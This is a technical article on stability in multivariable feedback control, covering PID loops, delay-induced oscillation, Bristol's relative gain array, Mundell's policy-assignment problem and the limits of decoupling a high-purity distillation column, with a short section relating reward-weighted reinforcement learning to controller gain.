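# Stability problems when one agent regulates many coupled objectives

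## Feedback, setpoints and coupling

Feedback control means measuring a quantity, comparing the measurement with a desired value, and acting to reduce the difference. Thermostats and cruise control work this way, and so do the hormones that keep blood sugar steady. The theory is simplest when there is only one quantity to regulate. Chemical plants, power grids and buildings have many, and an action meant for one of them usually changes others as well. Engineers call this coupling, or interaction. Because of it, regulators that each work well alone can oscillate or diverge when they work together. Software agents that learn from rewards can have the same problem when their designers give them more than one quantity to regulate.

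### One control loop

When the occupants of a house set the thermostat to 20 °C, that temperature is the setpoint, the level they want to maintain. The thermostat subtracts the measured temperature from the setpoint to get the error, which determines what the furnace does. The furnace warms the room, the thermometer measures the change, and the cycle repeats. This cycle of measurement, comparison and correction is called a control loop.

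A simple household thermostat, like the one in Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, only switches the furnace on and off. A heater with adjustable output allows a graded response, and most of industry computes that response in the same way. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, quote a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, which found that 97% of regulatory controllers used the PID rule (proportional, integral, derivative). If e(t) is the error at time t and u(t) is the command to the heater, u(t) is the sum of three terms:

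- Proportional action, kp · e(t), pushes in proportion to the present error.
- Integral action, ki · ∫ e(τ) dτ, adds up past error and keeps pushing harder until the error is gone.
- Derivative action, kd · de/dt, responds to how fast the error is changing, so it eases off as the room approaches the setpoint.

The constants kp, ki and kd are gains. A gain is how much an output changes per unit of input, so a controller's gain is how strongly it reacts to error.

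Proportional action alone usually leaves the output short of the setpoint. A furnace has to keep running to replace the heat that leaks through the walls, but under proportional control it runs only while some error remains. Åström and Murray simulate a process with three equal lags in series and raise its setpoint by one unit. With gains of 1, 2 and 5, the output settles 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 short, which matches 1/(1 + kp), where kp is the gain. Higher gain reduces the shortfall but makes the response more oscillatory, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable.

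Integral action removes the shortfall. If the loop settles, the accumulated error must have stopped changing, which can happen only when the current error is zero. Engineers like integral action so much because they can draw this conclusion without knowing anything about the house or the furnace. However, a large integral gain also makes the loop swing. Derivative action reduces the swings but amplifies measurement noise. On more than 100 boiler-turbine units in China's Guangdong province, 94.4% of controllers used only the proportional and integral terms.

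### How a loop becomes unstable

A loop is stable if it returns to rest after a small disturbance. The standard example is a weight on a spring, whose displacement q obeys q″ + 2ζq′ + q = 0 when time is suitably scaled. The number ζ is the damping ratio. *Feedback for physicists* (Bechhoefer, 2005) describes how a weight with ζ above 1 returns slowly to rest without overshooting, while one with ζ between 0 and 1 overshoots and swings back and forth by shrinking amounts, which is a damped oscillation. At ζ = 0.1 each full swing is about 53% as large as the one before it, and at ζ = 0.01 about 94%, so the motion dies out very slowly. At ζ = 0 the oscillation continues indefinitely, and below zero it grows, which is divergence. Divergence can also happen without oscillation, as when a thermostat wired backwards heats a room that is already too hot and the temperature keeps climbing.

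Feedback changes the damping of whatever it controls. For a process with a single lag under integral control, Bechhoefer derives a damping ratio of ζ = 1/(2√K), where K is the integral gain in scaled units. Raising K from 0.25, where the response does not overshoot, to 25 lowers the damping ratio from 1 to 0.1.

That loop never quite becomes unstable, however high the gain. Delay changes this. Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, describes a bather whose adjustments to the tap take d seconds to travel through the pipe. Let T be the water's departure from the ideal temperature. The bather corrects at a rate proportional to what they feel, and what they feel is the result of a setting made d seconds earlier:

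dT/dt = −k · T(t − d)

Here k is the bather's gain. Without delay, every positive k brings the water smoothly to its target. With delay, the outcome depends on the product kd. When kd is below 1/e (about 0.37), the temperature still settles without oscillating. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), it overshoots and then settles. Above π/2, the swings grow.

The upper limit is the point at which a steady oscillation can sustain itself. Substituting T = cos(ωt) into the equation gives −ω sin(ωt) on the left and −k cos(ωt − ωd) on the right. The two sides match when the delay is a quarter of a cycle, ωd = π/2, and the gain equals the frequency, k = ω, so kd = π/2. The University of Pittsburgh course notes *Delay equations in biology* use a theorem by Hayes to confirm that this is the stability boundary. With a five-second delay in the pipe, a bather who corrects by more than about 0.31 °C per second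 for each degree of discomfort will cause growing temperature swings, each lasting roughly 20 seconds, because each correction arrives after the error it was meant for has passed and adds to the next error.

Bechhoefer's general condition is that a loop reaches the edge of instability when a wave travelling once round it comes back at its original size and half a cycle late. That delay turns the wave upside down, and because the controller subtracts what it measures, the wave reinforces itself. This explains the critical gain of 8 in the three-lag process. At one frequency, each lag halves the wave and delays it by a sixth of a cycle. After three lags the wave is upside down and an eighth of its original size, and a gain of 8 restores its size. Several slow stages in a row therefore act much like a pure delay.

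### Two taps, two targets

Budd's bather cares only about temperature. *Analyzing the Shower Process* (Johnston, 2004) adds a second target, the total flow, and gives the shower separate hot and cold taps. Each tap affects both targets, because the total flow is the sum of the two streams and the temperature is the average of their temperatures, weighted by flow.

Suppose that the hot supply is at 60 °C, the cold supply is at 20 °C, and each tap delivers 5 litres a minute, for a total of 10 litres at 40 °C. For small adjustments, an extra litre of hot water changes the temperature by (60 − 40)/10 = 2 °C, and an extra litre of cold by (20 − 40)/10 = −2 °C. The four effects form a gain matrix:

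| Change per extra litre a minute | Hot tap | Cold tap |
|---|---|---|
| Flow (litres a minute) | +1 | +1 |
| Temperature (°C) | +2 | −2 |

Each column shows how one tap affects both quantities, and each row shows how both taps affect one quantity. If each tap moved only its own quantity, two of the four entries would be zero and the problem would split into two separate loops. Here, all four entries are nonzero. The matrix is also only a local approximation, and its temperature entries change with the mix.

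Adding controllers creates further connections. In a shower without controllers, a change in the temperature of the hot supply doesn't affect flow. Johnston (2004), in *Simulating the Shower Process*, adds proportional controllers for temperature and flow and finds that the same change now affects flow, because the temperature controller responds by moving a tap. Raising the gain of the flow controller brings flow closer to its setpoint but disturbs the temperature more.

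### Separate controllers or a single one

The simplest arrangement gives each quantity its own controller. One controller adjusts the hot tap to hold flow, and the other adjusts the cold tap to hold temperature. They take turns, and each corrects its whole error in one move. With both taps at 5 litres a minute, the bather raises the flow setpoint from 10 to 11. The flow controller opens the hot tap to 6. The water is now too warm, so the temperature controller opens the cold tap to 6, which brings flow to 12. The flow controller cuts the hot tap back to 5. The water is then too cool, so the temperature controller cuts the cold tap to 5, and flow returns to 10.

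The two controllers can repeat this cycle forever, although either one alone would reach its setpoint in a single move. If each corrected only half of its error at a time, the swings would roughly halve with every round and the shower would settle. If the mix contained more cold water than hot, controllers that corrected their full error would move the taps further with every round until one tap reached its limit.

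The task is easier for a single controller that reads both measurements and sets both taps, because it can solve the two equations together and add half a litre each of hot and cold water. Johnston suggests this, and also a plumbing alternative in which one valve sets the total flow and another device sets the ratio of hot to cold. But Skogestad notes in *Multivariable control* that a single controller needs a dynamic model of the whole process and can be hard to tune, and that if it fails, the whole system fails. Separate loops need little or no model, and operators can repair or retune them one at a time. This largely explains why engineers still use them on visibly coupled processes.

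### One agent and one reward

In another arrangement, reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Sutton and Barto note in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that they use the terms agent, environment and action for what engineers call the controller, the plant and the control signal.

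Reinforcement learning has no direct counterpart to the setpoint. The reward is a single number, however many things the designer cares about. Sutton and Barto give the example of a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical. The agent reads many sensors and chooses a temperature and a stirring rate, which ordinary control loops carry out, but its reward is just the rate of production. In another example, a robot arm earns +1 for each object it places and loses a little for every jerky movement, so its reward is a weighted sum of two aims, speed and smoothness.

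A shower agent could receive this reward at each step:

reward = −(flow error)² − w · (temperature error)²

The weight w sets how much an error in flow counts relative to an error in temperature. When the taps can meet both targets, the best setting does so whatever w is. When the hot tank runs low, w determines whether the bather gets a weak, warm flow or a strong, cool one. The agent may still observe flow and temperature separately, but the reward alone does not show which one missed its target.

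Training usually adjusts a policy by using a gradient. The policy contains many adjustable numbers, and the gradient gives the rate at which the expected reward changes with each one. Training moves all of the numbers a short step in the direction that raises the expected reward, then estimates the gradient again. The step size acts like a controller's gain.

The shower shows how closely the two correspond. Treat the two tap settings as the adjustable numbers and use the gain matrix above. One gradient step of size s multiplies the flow error by 1 − 4s and the temperature error by 1 − 16sw. With w = 1 and s = 0.15, the flow error falls to 40% of its size at each step, while the temperature error changes sign and grows by a factor of 1.4. The temperature settles only if s times w stays below 1/8. A designer who raises w to protect the temperature may therefore be the one who sets it swinging.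 (With equal parts of hot and cold, the two errors happen not to disturb each other during these steps. At other mixes they do.)

A learning agent can oscillate because its policy overcorrects while the agent acts, or because training overcorrects the policy. Some training methods add another feedback loop by adjusting a penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, according to whether the agent is breaking a limit.

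None of these arrangements guarantees that success with one quantity will extend to several. In *Decentralized control and decoupling*, Johansson gives a small example with two controllers designed in isolation. The system is stable when the coupling coefficients between the quantities they regulate are −0.5 and −1. Doubling both coefficients makes it unstable, even though the controllers are unchanged.

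## Two control loops that are stable alone and unstable together

Johansson's two loops became unstable when the coupling grew, although the controllers stayed the same. A slightly simpler pair of loops has a solution short enough to write out, and it shows that coupling can cause instability in two ways. Gentler control removes one kind of instability but only slows the other.

### The equations

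Let x₁ and x₂ be two actions, such as the openings of two valves, and let y₁ and y₂ be the quantities they regulate. All four are departures from the values at which both setpoints hold. Each valve changes its own quantity one for one, and the couplings a and b carry its effect to the other:

y₁ = x₁ + a·x₂

y₂ = b·x₁ + x₂

The gain matrix is therefore [[1, a], [b, 1]]. Each quantity has a controller with integral action only and a gain of k, so the command u₁ changes at the rate −k·y₁, and u₂ at the rate −k·y₂. The valves follow their commands with a lag T, which means that T·x₁′ = u₁ − x₁, and likewise for x₂. Differentiating this once and substituting for the commands gives

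T·x₁″ + x₁′ + k(x₁ + a·x₂) = 0

T·x₂″ + x₂′ + k(b·x₁ + x₂) = 0

When the second loop is off and x₂ stays at zero, the first equation describes the single-lag loop that Bechhoefer analysed, with a damping ratio of 1/(2√(kT)). At kT = 0.5 the ratio is 0.71, so a disturbance dies out after one small overshoot. The second loop behaves identically when the first is off, and neither loop on its own becomes unstable at any gain.

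With both loops on, there are two patterns in which the valves move in a fixed proportion to each other. Each pattern obeys

T·z″ + z′ + kμz = 0, with μ = 1 + √(ab) for one pattern and 1 − √(ab) for the other.

This is the equation of a single loop whose gain is μ times as large. The two values of μ are the eigenvalues of the gain matrix. Every motion of the pair is a mixture of the two patterns, so stability depends on the couplings only through their product, ab. If either coupling is zero, μ is 1 and the pair is exactly as stable as each loop alone.

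### Three outcomes

If ab is greater than 1, one value of μ is negative, and the valves run away without oscillating, like the furnace with the backwards thermostat. Suppose a = b = 2 and the first controller opens its valve by one unit to raise y₁. This also raises y₂ by 2, so the second controller closes its own valve by 2, which lowers y₁ by 4. This indirect effect is larger than the direct one, so y₁ ends up lower than it began. Reducing the gain slows the runaway but doesn't prevent it. The deviation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 2.7 lags at kT = 0.5, and every 21 lags at kT = 0.05.

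If ab lies between 0 and 1, both values of μ are positive and the pair settles at any gain, because the detour cancels only part of the direct effect. But the pair settles more slowly than a single loop. At ab = 0.81, one of the patterns has μ = 0.1, and at kT = 0.5 it fades about a tenth as fast as the error in a single loop.

A negative ab means that one coupling raises the other quantity and the other coupling lowers it. The detour now adds to the direct effect. That alone would only make the loop stronger, and a stronger loop of this type would still be stable, but the extra push arrives late, after the second controller and its valve have responded. Mathematically, μ becomes the complex number 1 ± i√|ab|, and the pair always oscillates to some degree. At the edge of stability the oscillation neither grows nor shrinks, so z = e^(iωt) must satisfy the equation:

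−Tω² + iω + k ± ik√|ab| = 0

The real part gives Tω² = k and the imaginary part gives |ω| = k√|ab|. Both equations hold only when kT|ab| = 1. The swings die out when kT|ab| is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

If a = 2, b = −2 and kT = 0.5, each loop alone is well damped, with a damping ratio of 0.71. Together, the loops have kT|ab| = 2, which is twice the stability limit. With a lag of 10 seconds, they oscillate with a period of about 79 seconds, and each swing is 2.7 times as large as the one before.

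### Slower loops or different partners

One fix is to lower the gain. At kT = 0.2, the product kT|ab| is 0.8 and the pair is barely stable. The damping ratio is about 0.06, and each swing is still 70% as large as the last. Each loop alone would now return to its setpoint without overshoot, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would find them conservatively tuned, even sluggish.

The other fix is to swap the pairing, so that the first controller moves the second valve and the second controller moves the first. The direct gains are then 2 and −2, and the cross-effects are both 1. To keep each loop as fast as before, the engineer halves both controller gains and reverses the sign of the one in the loop with the direct gain of −2. Relative to the direct effects, the couplings are now −0.5 and 0.5. Their product is −0.25, so kT|ab| is 0.125 at the original kT of 0.5. The damping ratio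 rises to 0.44, and each swing is about 4% as large as the last. In this example, changing the pairing improves damping far more than cautious tuning does, without slowing either loop.

Engineers who can't change the pairing can instead run the two loops at different speeds. Skogestad and Postlethwaite do this in the textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control* for a similar pair with couplings of 5 and −1 and no valve lag. With one loop five times as fast as the other, the damping ratio is 0.55, and with one loop about 22 times as fast, the oscillation disappears. The same remedy works on the pair above, where keeping the first loop at kT = 0.5 and running the second at one-eighteenth of that gain gives a damping ratio of about 0.95. The fast loop finishes each correction before the slow one has moved much, but one quantity is then controlled slowly.

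### Bristol's relative gain

Plants are rarely described by two simple equations, and the number of ways to pair actions with quantities grows quickly with the number of loops: 6 for three loops, 24 for four and 120 for five. Bristol (1966), in *On a new measure of interaction for multivariable process control*, proposed a way to compare these pairings using little more than the gain matrix. For each action and quantity, the relative gain, λ, is the effect of the action on the quantity when all the other loops are off, divided by the effect when the other loops are on and hold their own quantities perfectly at their setpoints.

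In the two-valve example, opening x₁ by one unit with the second loop off raises y₁ by 1. With the second loop on and y₂ fixed at zero, x₂ must equal −b·x₁, so y₁ rises by 1 − ab. The relative gain is

λ = 1/(1 − ab)

which is 0.2 for a = 2 and b = −2. The relative gains of all the possible pairs form the relative gain array. Each of its rows and columns adds up to 1, so the swapped pairing has a relative gain of 0.8. For larger systems, the array is the gain matrix multiplied, entry by entry, by the transpose of its inverse. Changing the units of measurement doesn't alter it.

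| Product ab | Relative gain λ | Two integral loops together |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Negative | Diverge at any gain |
| Between 0 and 1 | Above 1 | Settle at any gain, slowly if ab is near 1 |
| 0 | 1 | As stable as each loop alone |
| Below 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Oscillate, and are stable only if kT\|ab\| is below 1 |

A λ near 1 is best, because switching the other loop on or off then hardly changes the gain a controller works with. When λ is below 1, the other loop strengthens the effect of each action. For the two valves, the stability limit is kT < λ/(1 − λ), so kT must stay below 4 at λ = 0.8 and below 0.25 at λ = 0.2.

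When the relative gain is near 0, almost all of an action's effect on its quantity travels through the other loop, and the pairing should be swapped. Skogestad and Postlethwaite illustrate the extreme case with their own offices, one in Britain and one in Norway. Each author adjusts the heating in his own room according to the temperature in the other's, so the relative gain is exactly zero. After some trial and error they still find controller settings that work, though poorly, with one of the controllers reversed, so acceptable behaviour does not prove that a pairing is good.

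The textbook chapter *Interaction* describes the coupling as most severe at λ = 0.5, although the two-valve pair gets worse all the way down to zero. The two statements are consistent if the designer can swap the pairing, which turns λ into 1 − λ. The better pairing then never has a value between 0 and 0.5, so 0.5 is the worst that can remain. In Johnston's shower, the relative gain between the hot tap and the flow is the hot water's share of the mix. With equal parts of hot and cold, it is 0.5 and neither pairing is better. *Multivariable Feedback Control* gives the example of a soft drink that is 20% sugar and 80% water. Water and total flow have a relative gain of 0.8, so the larger stream, water, should regulate the amount and the smaller one, sugar, should regulate the sweetness.

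Large values of λ suggest that the process itself is hard to control. At λ = 10, ab is 0.9, and the two valves have nearly the same effect on the two quantities. The controllers must make big opposing moves to shift one quantity without the other, and small errors in the model matter much more. *Simple Frequency-dependent Tools for Control System Analysis, Structure Selection and Design* (Hovd and Skogestad, 1992) shows that the gain matrix loses its inverse if a single entry changes by the fraction 1/λ, here 10%. No controller can then set the two quantities independently. *Multivariable Feedback Control* treats values above about 5 to 10 as a sign of fundamental difficulty, which also limits what a decoupler can do.

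A negative λ means that an action's effect changes sign when the other loops are switched on. *Interaction* follows this change in a process with direct gains of 1 and couplings of 2 and 1, where λ is −1. If the second controller is purely proportional with gain k₂, the steady effect of the first action on its own quantity is (1 − k₂)/(1 + k₂). This effect is 1 when the second loop is off, 0 at k₂ = 1, and approaches −1 as k₂ grows. A first controller with integral action, tuned while the second loop was off, will therefore push in the wrong direction once k₂ passes 1. With the pairing reversed, the corresponding gain stays positive, falling from 2 towards 1.

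Engineers still choose pairings in this way. *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (2026) applies the relative gain array to the kiln section of a cement plant. The recommended pairing changes when the model has three separate flows of cooling air instead of a single uniform one. Six of the seven chosen pairs then have relative gains between 0.90 and 1.58, and the seventh has 4.91. The array is easy to compute, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the gains used to compute it.

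### Negative gains and loops that drop out

Bristol offered the rule against negative relative gains as a guide, without a general proof. Niederlinski proposed a related test in 1971. The Niederlinski index is the determinant of the steady-state gain matrix divided by the product of the gains on the chosen pairs:

NI = det G / (g₁₁ · g₂₂ · … · gₙₙ)

For two loops it equals 1 − ab, the reciprocal of the relative gain. A negative index means that the complete system is unstable, however low the controller gains. Niederlinski also believed the converse, that a positive index rules out this type of instability. Grosdidier (1986), in *Interaction Measures for Systems Under Decentralized Control*, corrects the theorem. The converse holds for at most two loops. The theorem also needs three assumptions besides integral action: the process is stable by itself, each loop is stable when all the others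 are off, and the combined response of controllers and process stays finite at high frequencies. (Niederlinski had left out the last one.)

Grosdidier, Morari and Holt published the corresponding result for relative gains in 1985. It applies to a stable process with as many actions as quantities and an invertible gain matrix. The controller on the pair in question has integral action and works on that pair only, and the same high-frequency condition holds. If the relative gain of the pair is negative, at least one of three things is true:

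- The complete system is unstable.
- The loop with the negative relative gain is unstable by itself.
- The remaining loops are unstable when that loop is switched off.

The proof is short when every loop has its own controller. Integral control needs negative feedback, so the process gain times the controller gain must be positive for a single loop, and the determinant of the product of the two gain matrices must be positive for several loops. The relative gain of a pair equals the pair's own gain times the determinant for the remaining loops, divided by the determinant for the whole system. The controller gains cancel out. If the pair, the remaining loops and the whole system all met the condition, the relative gain would be positive, so a negative relative gain means that at least one of them fails it.

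The second possibility in the list can be mistaken for a working design. With a = b = 2, the relative gain is −1/3 and the ordinary pair diverges. If an engineer reverses the sign of the second controller and cuts its gain to a tenth, both quantities settle when kT = 0.5. But the reversed controller works only because the first loop reverses the effect of the second controller's valve. When the first loop goes out of service, the second diverges.

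Control engineers say a system has integrity if it stays stable when one or more of its loops drop out. A loop can drop out because a thermocouple burns out, a valve sticks, or a heater reaches full power and can't respond to further commands. Integral action makes such faults worse, because a controller with a failed sensor keeps accumulating an error it can't remove. Operators therefore switch the loop to manual, and if the system has integrity, the remaining loops stay stable without retuning.

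*Variable Selection for Decentralized Control* (Skogestad and Morari, 1988) defines a property slightly stronger than integrity. A process with a given pairing is decentralized integral controllable if some set of separate integral controllers keeps it stable while operators turn down each gain independently by any amount, including to zero. With two loops, the test is simple because this property is equivalent to a positive relative gain and to a positive Niederlinski index. Grosdidier suggests that this may explain why the process industries made so little use of multivariable controllers at the time, since most of their coupled problems involved two loops.

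The equivalence doesn't hold in larger systems. Skogestad and Morari give a three-loop process with a positive index of 0.48 and a relative gain of −2.5 on one of its pairs, and a four-loop distillation column with positive relative gains on every pair and an index of −18.65. Neither pairing has the property, but the first passes the index test and the second passes the relative gain test. Some processes have no acceptable pairing at all. Grosdidier discusses a three-loop example by Koppel in which the first and third actions each have a positive relative gain with only one quantity, the same one for both. Separate controllers can't provide integrity there, although a controller that coordinates several actions might. Processes with unequal numbers of actions and quantities need a separate theory, and *Feasible Pairings for Decentralized Integral Controllability of Non-Square Systems* (2026)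 gives sufficient conditions for them.

All of these guarantees apply only at low gain. The pair with a = 2 and b = −2 has a relative gain of 0.2 and an index of 5, so it passes both tests, but it is unstable at kT = 0.5. Switching off either loop would stabilize it. Casasanta and Simpson-Porco (2026), in *A Lyapunov Characterization of Robust D-Stability with Application to Decentralized Integral Control*, prove a general form of the guarantee. Their condition involves only the steady-state gains of the process and the controllers. If it holds, there is some gain limit below which operators can tune, connect and disconnect the loops in any order. They describe their bound on this limit as qualitative because they don't yet know how it depends on the gain matrix. The exact limit for the two valves, kT|ab| < 1, is available only because the example is so small.

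### Mundell's assignment problem

Economists had encountered the pairing problem before Bristol's paper. Mundell (1962), in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, considered a government that keeps its exchange rate fixed and uses two instruments, the interest rate and the budget surplus, to pursue two targets, full employment without inflation and balanced international payments. Suppose there is full employment but a payments deficit, and the government uses the budget to correct payments and the interest rate to protect employment. It raises the budget surplus, which removes the deficit by reducing spending on imports but threatens a recession. It then lowers the interest rate until full employment returns. Spending and imports are now back where they started, but the lower interest rate has driven capital abroad, so the payments deficit is larger than before and grows with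 each round. With the opposite assignment, the government raises the interest rate to correct payments and lowers the budget surplus to restore employment. Spending again returns to its old level, but the higher interest rate has attracted capital, so the deficit shrinks with each round.

In terms of the two valves, the bad assignment has an ab greater than 1. Both instruments affect payments by changing how much the country spends, but the interest rate also moves capital, so it has relatively more influence on payments. If the government assigns the interest rate to employment, the cross-effects outweigh the direct ones. More cautious ministers would only drift away from their targets more slowly. Mundell's general rule is to pair each policy with the objective on which it has the most influence. He presents it as a companion to Tinbergen's principle that a government needs at least as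 many instruments as targets. Having enough instruments ensures that a solution exists, but a given set of responses may not lead to it.

Mundell's conclusion depends on capital that keeps responding to interest rates. *Fiscal and Monetary Policy for Internal and External Balance* reports a common criticism that investors may instead move a certain amount of money once after a rate rise and then stop. Mundell had anticipated something similar and thought it would change the size of the required policies but not the assignment. It would still weaken the scheme, because without the lasting flow of capital the two instruments do almost the same thing, ab approaches 1, and even the right assignment needs ever larger policy changes.

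### What steady-state measures miss

Relative gains computed from steady-state data don't measure how fast effects arrive, which can matter a great deal, as it did for the unstable pair of valves. They also don't reveal one-way coupling. *Multivariable Feedback Control* gives the example of a process with direct gains of 1, in which the first action changes the second quantity by 5 and the second action has no effect on the first quantity. Every chosen pair has a relative gain of exactly 1. The loops can't destabilize each other, because no disturbance can travel around both of them. But if they are equally fast, a change in the first setpoint can push the second quantity off its setpoint by up to 2.5 times the size of the change. To keep this error no larger than the change, the first loop has to be about five times slower than the second.

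The best pairing can also depend on how quickly the loops must act. Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe a large pressurized vessel, of the kind that separates oil from gas offshore, with one valve for liquid and one for vapour. The obvious pairing uses the liquid valve to control the liquid level and the vapour valve to control the pressure. The relative gains favour this pairing both at steady state and for very fast changes. Between these extremes, for oscillations with a period of about ten minutes, its relative gain is only about 0.25, while that of the reverse pairing is about 0.75. The reverse pairing performs better when the process has a delay of five seconds or more, because the loops then have to work in this middle range. With a delay of only one second, they can work faster, and the obvious pairing is better. Skogestad and Postlethwaite therefore recommend calculating relative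 gains at the speed at which the loops will operate, and using the steady-state values mainly to rule out pairs with negative relative gains.

Even a perfect array doesn't guarantee integrity for the controllers installed. *Interaction* describes a process with relative gains of 1 on both pairs, in which two high-gain controllers give a fast, well-behaved response, but breaking one loop makes the system unstable. The coupling makes this fast control possible, so the loops are stable only when both are closed, the reverse of the two-valve case.

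Calculating the relative gain array at every frequency doesn't always help either. Hovd and Skogestad constructed a three-loop process whose relative gains are the same at all frequencies. One pairing gives every loop a relative gain of 1, which is ideal by the usual rule. They tuned each controller separately by a standard method, and each loop was stable alone, but the three were unstable together. To stabilize the system, they had to reduce the controller gains by a factor of 125. An alternative pairing, with relative gains of 5, allowed control about five times as fast, though still very slow for that process.

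## A distillation column and the limits of decoupling

In some processes, separate loops work poorly however the actuators and controlled quantities are paired. Engineers can then place a decoupler between the controllers and the actuators, which converts each controller's command into a combination of actions that moves only that controller's quantity. In theory, a decoupler exists for any process whose gain matrix has an inverse, but on a high-purity distillation column, even one built from an accurate model can make control much worse.

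### Two products and two flows

A distillation column separates a mixture of two liquids by boiling. Vapour rises through a stack of trays while liquid runs down, and the two exchange material on every tray. The more volatile, or light, component collects at the top and the heavy component at the bottom. At the top, a condenser turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of it leaves as the top product, or distillate, and the rest returns to the column as reflux. At the bottom, a reboiler turns part of the liquid into vapour, called boilup, and the rest leaves as the bottom product.

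The operators want to hold the purity of both products steady, and they can adjust the reflux and the boilup. More reflux makes the top product purer but carries light component down into the bottom product. More boilup makes the bottom product purer but sends heavy component up into the top one. The two flows have almost exactly opposite effects on both purities.

Skogestad, Morari and Doyle (1988), in *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*, studied a column with 40 trays and a feed that is half light and half heavy. The top product should contain 99% light component and the bottom product 1%. Each product takes half the feed. The reflux is 2.7 times the feed, so most of the material is circulating inside the column at any moment.

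### Methods of decoupling

The shower with two taps shows how a decoupler works. An extra litre a minute of hot water warmed the mix by 2 °C, and an extra litre of cold cooled it by 2 °C. A static decoupler multiplies the controllers' commands by the inverse of the gain matrix. A command for one more litre a minute becomes half a litre more from each tap, and a command for one more degree becomes a quarter of a litre more hot water and a quarter of a litre less cold. Each controller can then work independently of the other.

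A static decoupler is exact only once the process has settled. If the hot water travels through a longer pipe, a request for more flow will briefly cool the shower. A dynamic decoupler inverts the process's response at every frequency, including its lags and delays. It requires a complete dynamic model and can be impossible to build, because compensating exactly for the longer pipe would mean acting before the request arrives. *Multivariable Feedback Control* describes a compromise in which the process is decoupled as well as possible at a single frequency, preferably near the speed at which the loops work, where reducing interaction usually helps most.

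Designers can also choose what each controller sees. Skogestad and Morari (1987), in *Implications of Large RGA Elements on Control Performance*, describe two common forms. Ideal decoupling leaves each loop with the gain it would have if the other were off. Simplified decoupling sends each command straight to its own actuator and adds only the cross-terms. If v₁ and v₂ are the controllers' commands, u₁ and u₂ the actions, and gᵢⱼ the effect of action j on quantity i, then

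u₁ = v₁ − (g₁₂/g₁₁) · v₂

u₂ = v₂ − (g₂₁/g₂₂) · v₁

The first command changes the second quantity by g₂₁ through the first actuator and by −g₂₁ through the second, so the two effects cancel. Using the second actuator also changes the command's effect on the first quantity from g₁₁ to g₁₁/λ, where λ is the relative gain. That effect becomes weaker if λ is above 1 and stronger if λ is between 0 and 1. In the shower example, where λ is 0.5, it doubles.

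Inverted decoupling has the same cross-terms but feeds them with the other actuator's actual position instead of the other controller's command:

u₁ = v₁ − (g₁₂/g₁₁) · u₂

u₂ = v₂ − (g₂₁/g₂₂) · u₁

This gives the same result as ideal decoupling without a matrix inversion, and it works better when an actuator reaches its limit. Skogestad's *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (2023) gives a version for mixing two streams that also fits the shower. One calculation sets the hot tap by multiplying the measured cold flow by the ratio needed for the desired temperature. The other sets the cold tap by subtracting the measured hot flow from the desired total. For 10 litres a minute at 45 °C, the taps settle at 6.25 litres of hot water and 3.75 of cold. If the cold tap can deliver only 3 litres, the hot tap drops to 5, so the total flow falls to 8 litres but the water stays at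 45 °C. A decoupler that computed both settings directly from the commands would leave the hot tap at 6.25, and the water would warm to 47 °C before the temperature controller could react.

One-way decoupling cancels only one of the two cross-effects. For example, the designer can keep the cross-term in the equation for u₁ and set u₂ = v₂. The second controller then doesn't disturb the first quantity, but the first controller still disturbs the second. With an accurate model, the remaining coupling runs only one way, so the loops can't destabilize each other.

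A fifth method uses the singular value decomposition, which splits any gain matrix into perpendicular combinations of actions, each producing its own perpendicular combination of outputs. The gain along each of these directions is a singular value. In the shower, opening both taps by the same amount changes only the flow, and opening one while closing the other changes only the temperature. The controller converts the measurements into errors along the output directions, applies a separate gain to each error, and converts the results back into actions. If each gain is inversely proportional to its direction's singular value, the result is a full decoupler. The designer can also choose a lower gain in the weak directions, which slows control there but makes the controller less sensitive to errors.

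### Strong and weak directions

Skogestad and colleagues reduced their column to four gains and a single lag of 75 minutes. They called the model crude but thought it captured the important behaviour. With flows measured as multiples of the feed rate, the gain matrix is:

| Change per unit of extra flow | Reflux | Boilup |
|---|---|---|
| Light fraction in the top product | +0.878 | −0.864 |
| Light fraction in the bottom product | +1.082 | −1.096 |

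The determinant is 0.878 × (−1.096) − (−0.864) × 1.082 = −0.0274. The relative gain between reflux and the top product is therefore 0.878 × (−1.096)/(−0.0274), or about 35, well above the warning level of 5 to 10.

If the operators raise the reflux by 1% of the feed and cut the boilup by the same amount, the light fraction rises by 0.017 in the top product and by 0.022 in the bottom one. These are large changes when the permitted impurity is 0.01. If they instead raise both flows by 1% of the feed, the top fraction rises by 0.00014 and the bottom fraction falls by 0.00014. The singular values for these two directions are 1.972 and 0.0139. Their ratio, 141.7, is the condition number, and a process with a high condition number is ill-conditioned.

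The difference in strength comes from a material balance. Reflux minus boilup determines how the feed divides between the two products. All the light component that enters must leave in one of them, so if the distillate flow falls by 1% of the feed, the light component's fractions in the two products must rise by a total of about 0.02, however well the trays work. Raising reflux and boilup by the same amount leaves the division of the feed unchanged and increases the circulation inside the column, which makes both products only slightly purer.

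A condition number can be high merely because of the units of measurement. To test for this, Skogestad and Morari rescaled the flows and compositions to make the condition number as small as possible. It fell only to 138, so the column's weak direction is not a result of the choice of units.

### A 20% error in each flow

A decoupler for this column depends on flows that no actuator delivers exactly. Skogestad and Morari describe an operator who tries to raise a flow from 100 to 110 but gets 111. This 1% error in the flow is a 10% error in the change. They doubt that engineers in the process industries can get the error in such changes much below 5 to 10%. In the 1988 simulations, the reflux changed by 20% more than the controller commanded and the boilup by 20% less.

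With perfect actuators, the gain matrix multiplied by its inverse gives the identity matrix, with 1 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the errors, the controllers face this matrix instead:

| Effect of one unit of command | Top controller | Bottom controller |
|---|---|---|
| On the top composition | 14.8 | −11.1 |
| On the bottom composition | 17.3 | −12.8 |

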